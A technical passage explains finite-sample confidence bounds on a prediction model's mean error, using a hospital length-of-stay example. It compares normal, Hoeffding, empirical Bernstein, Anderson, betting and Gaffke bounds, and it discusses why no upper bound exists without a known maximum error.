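The central limit theorem justifies the normal interval. As n grows, the distribution of the average approaches a normal curve and s approaches the true standard deviation, so the coverage approaches 95%. Austern and Mackey (2022), in *Efficient Concentration with Gaussian Approximation*, note that the classical inequalities hold at every sample size but are too wide, while the normal interval has no guarantee at any finite n. They also show that in very large samples, no method with a guarantee can have a smaller margin than the normal one. The normal margin is therefore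 the right standard for judging how much wider a guaranteed bound is than it needs to be.

By using the lower figure, the hospital loses the assurance that the bound works at n = 400 for every pattern of errors between 0 and 30 days. How much this matters depends mainly on skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. Absolute errors tend to be skewed to the right because they can't be negative and most are usually small, with a few large ones. When a test set happens to contain fewer large errors than expected, the average and the sample standard deviation both come out low, so the bound adds too small a margin to too low an average.

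*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives a formula for the damage. Applied to a one-sided upper bound, it says that the failure rate is approximately

δ + (skewness/(6√n)) · (2z² + 1) · φ(z),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence and φ(z), the height of the normal curve at z, is 0.103. An exponential distribution, which falls away steadily from a peak at zero, has a skewness of 2. If the hospital's errors were that skewed, the bound would fail in about 6.1% of test sets instead of 5%. The same source calculates that two-sided 95% intervals for an exponential population need about 5,000 cases before the failure rate on each side is within a tenth of the intended 2.5%, and it dismisses the textbook rule that 30 cases are enough. It also offers a correction, which adds (skewness/(6√n))·(2z² + 1) to z. With a skewness of 2, this raises the hospital's bound only from 2.65 to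 2.66 days.

Few hospitals would worry about a failure rate of 6.1%, but the correction relies on skewness estimated from the same 400 errors, which may not include a rare kind of failure. Suppose a model is off by 30 days for the one patient in 400 who has an unusual complication, and by exactly 2 days for everyone else. Its true error is 2.07 days. About 37% of test sets contain no patients with the complication, so every error in them is 2 days, the standard deviation is zero, and the normal bound is 2.00 days. The bound is therefore too low in 37% of test sets instead of the intended 5%. Correcting for skewness cannot help, because the errors in those test sets have no skewness.

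It is too low by only 0.07 days in this example, because no error can be larger than 30 days. A similar calculation applies to a test with 400 errors of exactly 2 days. If just under 0.75% of patients had a 30-day error and the rest had a 2-day error, this result would still occur more than 5% of the time, and the true error would be 2.21 days. Any bound with a 95% guarantee must therefore be at least 2.21 days after this result. The empirical Bernstein bound is 2.65 days, so about two-thirds of its 0.65-day margin is slack in the inequality.

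### How the intervals perform on medical images

Whether the normal approximation is good enough in practice depends on how real errors are distributed. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested the common kinds of confidence interval on the results of real models. They used 12 classification tasks and 12 segmentation tasks (outlining an organ or a tumour in a scan). With 19 models for each kind of task, they had 456 combinations of model and task.

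To measure coverage, they needed populations whose true averages they knew. For each combination, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's actual test results and treated it as the population, except for two of the segmentation measures, where they drew directly from the observed values. In the main experiments, they drew 10,000 artificial test sets at each of several sizes from 10 to 250, computed the intervals for each set, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value.

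The segmentation scores are closest to the hospital's problem, because each scan gets its own score and people report the average. The most common score, the Dice coefficient, measures how much the model's outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 to 1. With 10 scans, nominal 95% intervals based on the t distribution covered the mean Dice score 92.5% of the time. These intervals are like those from the normal approximation, but wider in small samples. Bootstrap intervals covered the mean only 88% to 89% of the time. By 50 scans, the best bootstrap method was as reliable as the t interval. The basic bootstrap, which reflects the resampled averages around the observed one, was nearly always the least reliable.

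Coverage was worse for scores that measure the average distance between the two outlines. Like absolute errors, these distances cannot be negative, and a few are very large. Reaching 92.5% coverage typically took about 25 scans for the mean Dice score and about 75 for one of the average distances. For a quarter of the models and tasks, that distance required about 125 scans. André and colleagues found that skewness accounted for about 48% of the variation in how quickly coverage approached 95%. They traced most of the severe failures in segmentation to outliers.

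The worst failures were in classification, on a skin-lesion dataset with 98% of its cases in one class. The percentile bootstrap takes its limits directly from the resampled averages. With 50 test cases, its intervals covered the true accuracy less than 60% of the time for six models that were about 98% accurate. A model that accurate makes no errors on about 36% of such test sets, and the interval then shrinks to a point.

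The study also compared the widths of the intervals for the mean Dice score. For a typical standard deviation of 0.22 on the 0-to-1 scale, Hoeffding's interval was more than three times as wide as the t interval. For models whose scores varied less, it was about seven times as wide. The ratio is roughly the same for the hospital, where the standard deviation is a tenth of the range. The empirical Bernstein interval was wider than Hoeffding's until the test set reached about 200 scans. At 2,000 scans it was still over twice as wide as the t interval, and the ratio never falls below 1.51 however large the test set. Even at that ratio, it takes 2.28 times as many scans to match the width of the t interval.

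The general formula for Hoeffding's margin in the paper's supplement has an error: the range is under the square root but isn't squared. This doesn't affect the study's results for the Dice score, whose range is 1, but using the formula for the hospital would shrink its two-sided margin from 2.04 days to 0.37.

The results support using t intervals for the average of a bounded, moderately skewed score once there are 50 or so cases, but they are weaker evidence that the guarantee is unnecessary. The artificial test sets came from distributions fitted to the original test results, and the smoothing moved scores only slightly from values that some scan had received. A rare failure absent from the original test set was therefore absent from the simulated population too, so an interval that did not account for it lost no measured coverage. The authors acknowledge that they measured coverage against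 a surrogate for the real population.

The Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals are very wide partly because their guarantee holds for any distribution at any sample size, which is the reason André and colleagues give. But much of the width comes from the inequalities themselves, which reduce the test results to an average and at most a standard deviation. Newer bounds based on betting use the individual errors and keep the same guarantee. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that in large samples a betting interval is at least as narrow as the one that Bernstein's inequality, a close relative of Bennett's, would give if the true variance were known.

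## Tighter bounds from the full list of test errors

*Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean* (Gaffke, 2005) proposed a method that uses every individual test error. Its guarantee remained a conjecture until July 2026. The method gives the hospital a 95% upper bound of about 2.75 days. The empirical Bernstein bound gives 3.45 days, and the normal approximation, which has no guarantee, gives 2.65 days.

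Two other methods also use the full list of errors. Anderson's method bounds the whole distribution of errors and derives a bound on the mean from it. Betting methods test candidate values of the mean one at a time. Both help explain Gaffke's bound, and betting is still better for some kinds of test.

### Anderson's bound on the whole distribution

The statistician T. W. Anderson published his bound in 1969. It starts from the distribution function, which gives, for every size t, the share of future patients whose error is at most t. The corresponding share of test patients is an estimate of it. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far these estimates can be too high. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every t at once,

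true share of errors up to t ≥ test share − ε, where ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For the hospital, ε is 0.061. If half of the test errors are at most 1 day, then at least 43.9% of future errors are too. Similar limits hold simultaneously for every other error size.

Anderson's bound is the highest mean that these limits allow. To find it, take the smallest 6.1% of the test errors and change them all to 30 days. This gives

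Anderson's bound = test error + ε·(B − a),

where a is the average of the test errors that were changed. Hoeffding's bound is the test error plus εB, so Anderson's is never higher, as Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, prove for confidence levels of 50% and above.

The improvement is tiny for the hospital, because the smallest absolute errors of a reasonable model are close to zero. If a were 0.1 days, the bound would fall by 0.006 days. Anderson's method helps more with a lower limit on the mean, where it changes the largest errors to zero. It also helps more when no loss is near zero. Suppose three test losses on a scale from 0 to 1 are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Then ε is 0.707, and Anderson's method moves the lowest 70.7% of the distribution to 1 and leaves the other 29.3% at 0.4. Its bound is 0.82, while Hoeffding's is 0.94.

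Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, report that Anderson's bound is usually much tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound, except when the variance is very small relative to the range and the sample is large enough. The hospital's test is one of these exceptions. They also proved the coverage of a new bound that is at least as tight as Anderson's for every possible sample. To their knowledge, it was the first such bound in the 52 years since Anderson's.

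### Betting against a candidate mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas treat the problem as a game. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the true error could be as high as m = 4 days. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each test patient in turn that the error will be below m. If the error is L, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(m − L).

The gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing L, and may base it on the results of earlier patients. The stake must be between 0 and 1/(B − m), so that the capital can't go negative even if L = B.

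If the true error is m or more, each bet is at best fair, so the expected capital never exceeds 1. By Markov's inequality, the capital then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the hospital can therefore reject m at 95% confidence if the capital reaches 20. It repeats the game for other candidates, and its upper bound is the highest candidate it does not reject. This bound can be too low only if the gambler reaches 20 when betting against the true error, which happens in at most 5% of test sets.

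With a stake of 0.03 against m = 4, an error of 1 day multiplies the capital by 1.09 and an error of 20 days multiplies it by 0.52. If future errors have a mean of 2.4 days and a standard deviation of 3.0 days, the capital grows by about 4% per patient and typically reaches 20 after about 70 patients. Candidates closer to 2.4 days take longer to reject, and 400 patients may not be enough to reject them.

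A good stake is larger when the errors vary less, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set it using the variance of the errors seen so far. STaR-Bets (Vorácek and Orabona, 2025) recalculates the stake after each case from the capital still needed and the number of cases left. In both methods the stakes depend on the order of the cases, so shuffling the same 400 errors can change the bound.

### Choosing the stake in hindsight

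Nobody can know the best constant stake in advance, but after the test it is easy to compute which one would have produced the most capital. Zhu and Duchi (2026) proved in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that this maximum capital can be used without correction. If the true error is m or more, the maximum reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, as Wang and Zhao had conjectured in 2003. Markov's inequality doesn't apply to the maximum, because the expected capital is at most 1 for each fixed stake, but the expected maximum over all stakes can be higher.

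The proof is short. Let Z_i = (B − L_i)/(B − m) for patient i. This is never negative, and its mean is at most 1 if the true error is m or more. Write the stake as t = λ(B − m), which lies between 0 and 1, so that the final capital is

C(t) = ∏ (1 − t + tZ_i).

Let the stopping point τ be the first value of t, increasing from 0, at which C(t) reaches 1/δ, or 1 if it never does. Whenever the maximum of C(t) is at least 1/δ, C(τ) equals 1/δ, so by Markov's inequality it is enough to show that the expected value of C(τ) is at most 1.

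Let C₋ᵢ(t) be the same product without patient i. The derivative of C(t) is Σ (Z_i − 1)·C₋ᵢ(t), and integrating it gives

C(τ) = 1 + Σ (Z_i − 1) ∫ C₋ᵢ(t) dt, with each integral running from 0 to τ.

If τ did not depend on patient i, independence would make the expected value of each term at most zero, and the proof would be finished. We therefore replace τ in the term for patient i with the stopping point computed without that patient. This never decreases the term. If Z_i is above 1, leaving the patient out delays the stop, so a positive factor multiplies a longer integral. If Z_i is below 1, leaving the patient out brings the stop forward, so a negative factor multiplies a shorter integral. The new sum is therefore at least C(τ), and its expected value is at most 1.

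For moderately skewed errors, the best stake in hindsight gives the hospital a bound of about 2.8 days, much lower than 3.45 days. As the test set grows, the margin approaches σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), which is still 1.49 times the normal approximation's margin at 95% confidence. The excess comes from Markov's inequality, which is exact only when the capital always ends at either 0 or 1/δ.

### Gaffke's bound

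Gaffke's bound adds one imaginary error of the maximum size, B, to the list of test errors and then averages the list with random weights:

T = D₀·B + D₁·L₁ + … + Dₙ·Lₙ.

The weights D₀, …, Dₙ follow the uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every combination of nonnegative weights that add up to 1 equally likely. They are like the lengths of the n + 1 pieces of a stick broken at n random points. The test errors stay fixed and only the weights vary. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of T, which for 95% confidence is the value that T falls below 95% of the time.

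To compute it by simulation:

1. Draw n + 1 random numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their sum. These are the weights.
2. Compute the weighted average of the n test errors and B.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the averages, and take the 9,500th.

In Python, with the losses in an array and `rng` as a NumPy random generator, this takes three lines:

```python
w = rng.exponential(size=(10_000, n + 1))
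w /= w.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)
bound = np.quantile(w @ np.append(losses, B), 0.95)
```

Learned-Miller and Thomas find 10,000 repetitions adequate at 95% confidence, and higher confidence levels require more. For the hospital, the simulation error is typically less than 0.01 days.

The distribution of T is centred at 2.47 days, the average of the hospital's 400 errors and the added 30 days. Its standard deviation is 0.16 days and its 95% quantile is about 2.75 days, so the margin over the test error is about 0.35 days, compared with 0.25 days for the normal approximation. If the errors had the same mean and spread and a skewness of about 2, a test with 50 patients would give a margin of about 1.8 days. This is less than half the 3.78 days from relative entropy, the tightest of the earlier bounds at that size. With 4,000 patients the margin would be 0.09 days, compared with 0.19 for empirical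 Bernstein and 0.08 for the normal approximation.

Small examples don't need a simulation. Put the losses on a scale from 0 to 1, and take a candidate θ that is at least as large as every loss. In terms of the exponential numbers E₀, …, Eₙ, T is at least θ when

E₀·(1 − θ) ≥ Σ (θ − x_i)·E_i.

The right-hand side cannot be negative, and an exponential number exceeds c with probability e^(−c). Averaging over E₁, …, Eₙ then gives

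P(T ≥ θ) = (1 − θ)ⁿ / ∏ (1 − x_i).

Setting this probability to δ and solving for θ gives

bound = 1 − (δ·∏ (1 − x_i))^(1/n),

which is correct whenever the result is at least as large as the largest loss. For the losses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.0216, whose cube root is 0.28, so the bound is 0.72. Anderson's bound was 0.82 and Hoeffding's 0.94. A gambler who staked the maximum on every case would also get 0.72, because the capital against θ would be 0.432/(1 − θ)³, which equals 20 at the same θ.

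For the test with 400 errors of exactly 2 days, the formula gives 30 − 28 × 0.05^(1/400), or 2.21 days. No bound with a 95% guarantee can be lower than this after that result.

When each prediction is either right or wrong, Gaffke's bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k predictions are wrong, T is the sum of their weights and the weight on the added loss of 1. T is then a sum of k + 1 of the n + 1 weights, so it has a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, whose 1 − δ quantile is the Clopper–Pearson bound.

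### From conjecture to theorem

Learned-Miller and Thomas, who rediscovered the bound without knowing of Gaffke's paper, explain where the random weights come from. Let u_i be the share of the population with an error no larger than the ith smallest test error. If the hospital knew these shares, it could calculate an upper bound on the mean error that is certain to hold. The difference between neighbouring shares is the share of the population whose errors lie between two neighbouring test errors, and in the worst case all those errors equal the larger of the two. For people with errors above the largest test error, the worst case is 30 days.

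The hospital does not know the shares, but it knows how they vary from one test set to another. If the errors have a continuous distribution, the shares behave like n numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1 and sorted. The gaps between such numbers have the uniform Dirichlet distribution, so T is the worst-case mean for a random set of shares.

This explanation is not a proof. Anderson's bound uses a single region of possible shares, fixed before the test, that contains the true shares with 95% probability. Gaffke's bound uses whichever 95% of the possible shares give the lowest means for the observed errors, so it is never higher than Anderson's. But this region and the true shares both depend on the sample, so the probability that the region contains the true shares might be below 95%.

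Learned-Miller and Thomas proved the guarantee for right-or-wrong losses and for losses that take only two values, one of them the maximum. They also simulated 10,000 samples from each of many other distributions and found no violation. Phan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the bound was remarkably tight but had "eluded a proof of guaranteed coverage".

Vlassis and Thomas proved the conjecture in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (9 July 2026). In their theorem, X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and nonnegative, with means of at most 1. Let K be the probability, over the random weights D_i alone, that ΣX_iD_i ≤ 1. Then the probability that K ≤ δ is at most δ, for every n and every δ. Setting X_i = (B − L_i)/(B − R) gives the guarantee for the upper bound, because K is then the probability that T is at least R.

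With one test case, the theorem is just Markov's inequality. The bound is B − δ(B − L), and it is too low only if B − L is more than 1/δ times its mean. For larger n, *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is enough to consider losses with at most two possible values. Any distribution with mean R is a mixture of distributions that also have mean R and take at most two values. We can therefore treat each loss as drawn in two steps, first picking one of these distributions and then one of its values. After the first step, the losses are still independent and have the same mean, but their distributions usually differ. A proof for identically distributed losses thus leads naturally to the more general case that Vlassis and Thomas treat.

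### How much room for improvement is left

Ming and colleagues prove that, as the test set grows, the endpoints of the two-sided Gaffke and normal intervals come to differ by a negligible fraction of the width, so the guarantee adds almost no width in large samples. They also prove that the Gaffke interval has the smallest possible limiting width when the confidence level rises towards 100% as the test set grows, and they know of no other interval that is optimal in all these senses.

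At practical sample sizes, the Gaffke interval's extra width over the normal interval depends on how much the losses vary. In their simulations with 1,000 losses spread evenly from 0 to 1, the 95% Gaffke interval had an average width of 0.0367, compared with 0.0358 for the normal interval computed from the true standard deviation. For losses concentrated around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the Gaffke interval was 13% wider than the normal one with 1,000 losses and 57% wider with 100. The added worst-case losses widen the interval more when the other losses are close together.

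Austern and Mackey's interval has the same limiting width and a guarantee at every sample size, but it approaches that width more slowly. In the example with 100 concentrated losses, its average width was 0.211, compared with 0.048 for Gaffke's. Ming and colleagues computed the Austern and Mackey interval on a coarse grid, which makes it somewhat too wide, but they don't expect this to explain the whole difference.

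Gaffke's bound is also never looser than betting with the best constant stake in hindsight, for any set of test errors. SymPol, a method from an earlier paper by the same group, gives a bound between these two. For each k, it considers every way to choose k of the n cases and averages the final capitals of gamblers who stake the maximum on the chosen cases. It then takes the largest of these averages. In one simulation, Ming and colleagues drew samples of 30 values from an exponential distribution whose mean was 20% above the value under test. At the 5% level, Gaffke's test rejected that value in 19% of samples and SymPol in 9%. When the value under test was correct, they rejected it in only 2.7% and 0.8% of samples, below the permitted 5%. With rejection thresholds adjusted to use the full 5%, the two tests had almost the same power, so most of Gaffke's advantage came from using more of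 the permitted 5%.

For any test set of two or more cases, Ming and colleagues construct a valid interval that is never wider than Gaffke's and is sometimes slightly narrower. In their 95% construction for three or more cases, the upper limit improves only when all but one of the losses lie within 2% of the maximum. No useful model has errors like that, and Ming and colleagues consider the improvement mainly of theoretical interest.

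Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) prove in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* that any such improvement has to rank the possible samples differently. Their argument, applied to an upper bound, uses the same kind of population as the earlier example of 400 identical errors. Suppose the test gives a Gaffke bound of U. A test set of n identical losses, each equal to some c, would give the same bound. For the hospital's bound of 2.75 days, c is about 2.5 days. Suppose also that in some population the loss is c with probability slightly above δ^(1/n) and B otherwise. The probability that all n test losses equal c is then slightly above δ, and the true mean is just below U. A competing bound with the same ranking would have to give the original test set and the identical-loss test set the same value. If that value were noticeably lower than U, it would be below this population's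 true mean in more than a share δ of test sets.

The same reasoning explains why Hoeffding's inequality is easy to improve. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (Phan and Learned-Miller, 2026) shows that every ranking of samples has a best valid bound, which can be found by searching over populations. Hoeffding's inequality ranks samples by their average, and the best bound for that ranking is tighter than Hoeffding's.

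### Comparisons with 5, 10 and 30 cases

*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compares Gaffke's interval with eight others on small samples. Each loss was 0, ½ or 1, and the populations were 3,321 evenly spaced combinations of probabilities for these values. Abraham enumerated every possible test result, so the coverage figures are exact for most of the methods. The table gives the lowest coverage over all the populations and the average width of the two-sided 95% intervals.

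| Interval | Lowest coverage, n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 | Average width, n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting | 99.1% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Anderson | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.802 | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
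| Student's t | 6.1% | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.619 | 0.451 | 0.251 |

Gaffke's interval was the narrowest of the intervals with guaranteed coverage. It was 17 to 20% narrower than the betting interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas and 19 to 37% narrower than Anderson's. The betting interval's coverage of 94.6% comes from approximations in the calculation rather than a failure of the method. Student's t interval was only 4 to 6% narrower than Gaffke's, and its lowest coverage was far too low because it shrinks to a point whenever all the test losses are the same.

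The average width counts rare populations, including many with very large errors, as much as common ones, so the percentages may not apply to a particular model. The ranking seems more robust. Abraham got the same results with losses of 0, 0.1 and 1 and with five possible values. In a comparison that included STaR-Bets, Ming and colleagues found Gaffke's interval the narrowest in each of five other populations, although they averaged only five simulated datasets per setting. With five cases, Gaffke's interval still covers about two-thirds of the range on average, which is rarely narrow enough to support a decision.

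Computing these bounds is now practical. T has no simple distribution in general, but T is below y exactly when a weighted sum of independent gamma-distributed numbers is below zero. Abraham calculates the probability of this by numerical integration and searches for the y that gives the required confidence. When the losses take only a few distinct values, computing an interval takes less than a millisecond for any n. In tests, the endpoints were accurate to 10⁻¹² of the range.

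Abraham's free packages for Python and R are both called `gaffke`. The function `gaffke_ci(counts, values, alpha)` returns a two-sided interval, so the upper end of the interval for `alpha=0.10` is a one-sided 95% upper bound. The list of values must include the largest possible loss, even if no test case had it. If the hospital left out 30 days, the software would treat the largest observed error as the maximum, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

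### Independence, a common mean and when to bet

The theorem behind Gaffke's bound requires the test losses to be independent, though they need not be identically distributed. For the theorem to bound the true error, the losses must also have the same mean. Random draws from one population meet both conditions.

Fixed quotas from different groups may not give every test loss the same mean. Suppose the hospital tests 200 patients from a surgical ward, where the true error is 1 day, and 200 from a medical ward, where it is 4 days. Bissias and Learned-Miller point out that when the means differ, the theorem guarantees a lower bound only for the largest mean, not the average. Similarly, it guarantees an upper bound only for the smallest mean. Here, the theorem guarantees only that the upper bound will be at least 1 day in 95% of tests, although the average over the two wards is 2.5 days. Hoeffding's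 inequality covers that average because its proof uses each loss's own mean. The hospital could also draw its 400 patients at random from both wards together, so that each draw has the same expected loss.

Betting does not require the test cases to be fully independent. If each stake is chosen before its case is seen, the expected loss of each new case, given all earlier ones, only has to equal the true error. Zhu and Duchi rank the methods by how much they assume. Their proof for the best stake in hindsight requires this equality to hold given all the other cases, both earlier and later. Their new generalisation of the Clopper–Pearson test requires the same, and it reaches the same power as the normal approximation in large samples.

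The weaker condition matters when earlier results influence which cases to test next. To label fewer cases, a tester might start with a random sample, notice that the model does badly on elderly patients, and then test more of them. If the tester reweights each loss to correct for the changed sampling, its expected value given the past is still the true error. But the losses are no longer independent, because their spread depends on earlier results. The theorem for Gaffke's bound does not cover this kind of test. Betting does, if the reweighted losses have a known maximum, and it remains valid if the tester stops early. For a fixed number of independent random cases, Gaffke's bound is the better choice.

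## Errors with no known maximum

All the upper bounds on the mean absolute error so far have relied on the 30-day cap. Many losses have no such cap. An absolute error can't be negative, but an error in predicting an insurance claim or a repair time can be of any size. So can the error of the hospital's model if some patients stay for months and nothing limits the predictions. Suppose the hospital drops its cap and the test results stay the same, with an average error of 2.4 days, a standard deviation of 3.0 days and a largest error of 22 days over 400 patients. A theorem in Bahadur and Savage (1956), *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, implies that without further assumptions, neither these results nor those of a larger test give any upper bound on the true error.

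### How one rare error defeats every upper bound

Suppose the model predicts the logarithm of a patient's stay and then converts it to days. A 5-day stay has a logarithm of 1.6. A mistyped laboratory value might push the predicted logarithm to 13.8, which converts to about a million days. If this happens to one patient in 100,000, it raises the true error by 10 days, from 2.4 to 12.4. The probability that a test set of 400 patients contains no such patient is (1 − 1/100,000)^400, or 99.6%. In that case, the hospital gets the same results as it would from a model without the fault.

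The proof generalises this example. Let F be the distribution of errors in any population, with mean R, and let U be an upper bound with a 95% guarantee for every population of non-negative errors with a finite mean.

1. Choose any number m above R and a small probability p. Build a second population in which an error comes from F with probability 1 − p and otherwise equals h, where h = (m − (1 − p)R)/p. Its mean is m.
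2. With probability (1 − p)^n, a test set from the second population contains only errors drawn from F, and nobody could tell which population it came from.
3. U may be below m in at most a share δ of the test sets from the second population. By step 2, it can therefore be below m in at most a share δ/(1 − p)^n of those from F.
4. This holds for every p, however small, so the share for F is at most δ. It also holds for every m, so U must be infinite in at least a share 1 − δ of the test sets from F.

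At 95% confidence, a valid upper bound is infinite at least 95% of the time, even for a model that never makes a large error. More test cases do not help, because a large error can always be rare enough for a larger test to miss.

Bahadur and Savage worked with quantities that can be positive or negative. They considered any set of distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution, and any mixture of two distributions is also in the set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a textbook version, in which a confidence interval that is valid for all distributions with a finite mean must contain any given number with probability at least 1 − δ. Non-negative errors cannot have a negative mean, so only the upward half of the argument applies to them, but that half is enough to rule out an upper bound.

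Knowing that the variance is finite does not help, because adding one enormous but finite error leaves it finite. Knowing that a maximum exists does not help either if its value is unknown. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) makes the same point about average rewards in simulated systems. Even in a system with finitely many states, an outcome with probability τ and value v/τ adds v to the mean, however small τ is.

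The normal approximation still gives a finite number, 2.65 days for the hospital, but for the model with the fault this is too low in about 99.6% of test sets. Romano (2004) notes in *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems* that for most nonparametric models the worst-case false rejection rate of the t-test is 100% at every sample size.

### Lower bounds without a maximum

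A lower bound on the true error is possible even when errors have no cap. It fails only if the test error is far above the true error, which is rare when errors cannot be negative. Missing the rare enormous errors makes the test error too low, which cannot make a lower bound too high. With one test patient, Markov's inequality guarantees that the error exceeds 20 times its mean at most 5% of the time, so one-twentieth of the observed error is a valid 95% lower bound on the mean. Gat (2008), in *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation*, constructed lower bounds for any number of positive observations and noted that no upper bound is possible without additional assumptions.

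The theorem behind Gaffke's test applies to non-negative numbers. The errors L are already non-negative, so the theorem gives a lower bound directly, without the maximum B. The upper bound needed B because it applied the theorem to B − L. For the lower bound, the hospital adds an imaginary error of 0 instead of B, averages the list with the same random weights, and takes the 5% quantile, which is about 2.16 days.

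A lower bound that uses only the total of the errors is much weaker. Phan and Learned-Miller use an earlier result that, if the true error is v, the total of n errors reaches c with probability at most 1 − (1 − v/c)^n, provided v/c is small enough. Setting this equal to δ gives

lower bound = total × (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n)).

The hospital's total is 960 days, so the bound is only 0.12 days. In the worst case for this bound, a single patient accounts for the entire total, but the hospital's list of errors shows that this didn't happen.

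Two other tests for non-negative data lead to lower bounds. Wang and Zhao's test uses the best stake in hindsight, and Zhu and Duchi's test generalises the Clopper–Pearson test. Each gives a p-value for a candidate mean. If the true mean is no higher than the candidate, the p-value is 5% or lower in at most 5% of tests. Using the smaller of two p-values normally requires a correction, but Zhu and Duchi prove that a combined test using the smaller of these two is valid without one. They compared the tests with older valid methods on six kinds of data, with 1,024 simulations for each setting. The generalised Clopper–Pearson test and the combined test were substantially more powerful than the older methods, even for a distribution with infinite variance. With 1,000 cases and finite variance, their power was close to that of the t-test, which rejected true hypotheses too often. The comparison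 did not include Gaffke's test.

*Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) proves that the inequality behind SymPol holds even when the test cases have different means. If the hospital tests fixed numbers of surgical and medical patients, SymPol therefore gives a lower bound on the average of the patients' expected errors, whereas Gaffke's theorem gives one only on the larger of the two groups' expected errors.

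When errors are non-negative with no known maximum, a test can show that a model's average error is too high but not that it is low enough. Zhu and Duchi suggest using such methods to certify that average revenue exceeds a threshold or that average spending stays within a budget. Certifying revenue requires only that the amounts are never negative, but certifying spending requires a known maximum for individual amounts.

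### The largest observed error

Hoeffding's guarantee is lost if B is set to 22 days, the largest error in the test, although the margin would fall from 1.84 to 1.35 days. If the guarantee still held, this method would give a finite upper bound for every population without any assumptions, which the theorem rules out. Setting B to twice or ten times the largest error fails for the same reason.

The test does limit how often larger errors occur. If errors have a continuous distribution, the hospital can be 95% confident that at most 0.75% of future errors exceed the largest of the 400 it has seen, but it can't tell by how much. Training records from 50,000 patients would lower that percentage but still wouldn't show how large the errors could be. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists the top of the range among the quantities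 that Bahadur and Savage showed to be "uncontrollable". Any upper limit computed from the data will almost always be too low for some populations.

### Capping predictions and outcomes

A valid B has to come from outside the test results. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, avoid the impossibility by assuming a known range, as the earlier sections do. Percentages and five-star ratings have a range by definition, but somebody has to establish the range of other quantities.

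The hospital can easily cap the model's predictions with a line of code that replaces any prediction above 90 days with 90. The capped model is a new predictor, so the hospital must add the cap before the test. If no patient stays longer than 90 days, the cap never increases an error.

Capping the predictions does not limit the actual stays. The hospital may have a rule that patients move to another institution after 90 days, or it may redefine the outcome as days spent in hospital during the first 90. The redefinition ensures that B = 90, but the test then no longer measures how well the model predicts the full length of stays over 90 days.

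The guarantee still holds if B is larger than the true maximum error. Phan and colleagues prove that a range wider than the true one can only make their bound looser. The table shows how much looser the hospital's bound becomes with a larger B if the 400 test errors stay the same.

| Largest possible error | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4.24 | 3.45 | 2.75 |
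| 90 days | 7.91 | 4.75 | 3.1 |
| 365 days | 24.7 | 10.7 | 5.1 |

Gaffke's bound rises least, but it must still allow for errors the test may have missed. By the rule of three, errors of the maximum size could affect about 3/n of patients without appearing in the test, which would add about 3B/n to the mean. For B = 365 and n = 400, this is 2.7 days, almost the whole margin. This amount is proportional to 1/n, so it shrinks quickly as the test set grows.

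### Bounding the clipped error

The hospital can also change the loss instead of the predictions or outcomes. The clipped error is the smaller of |y − f(x)| and a limit c that the hospital chooses before the test. With c = 30, every error above 30 days counts as 30, so B = 30 and every method for bounded losses applies. No test error exceeded 30 days, so the 95% Gaffke bound on the mean clipped error is again 2.75 days.

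The mean absolute error equals the mean clipped error plus the average amount by which errors exceed c, and the test cannot give an upper bound on the second part. An upper bound on the mean clipped error is therefore not an upper bound on the mean absolute error. For the model with the mistyped laboratory values, the mean clipped error is about 2.4 days, while the true mean absolute error is 12.4 days. A lower bound on the mean clipped error is also a lower bound on the mean absolute error, because clipping never increases an error.

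The report is more informative if it also includes a bound on how often errors exceed c. Whether an error exceeds c is a right-or-wrong loss, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. The hospital can state each of the two bounds with 97.5% confidence, which gives 95% confidence overall. It can then report that the mean clipped error is at most about 2.8 days and that at most 0.92% of future errors exceed 30 days. Bounding a quantile of the errors instead of their mean doesn't require a maximum either.

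Clipping is appropriate when the harm stops growing with the error. If the hospital reviews every patient's bed booking after 30 days, a prediction wrong by 300 days may do no more harm than one wrong by 30. An insurer cannot make the same argument about a claim it underestimated by a hundred million, because it has to pay the full amount.

### Assuming a limit on the variance

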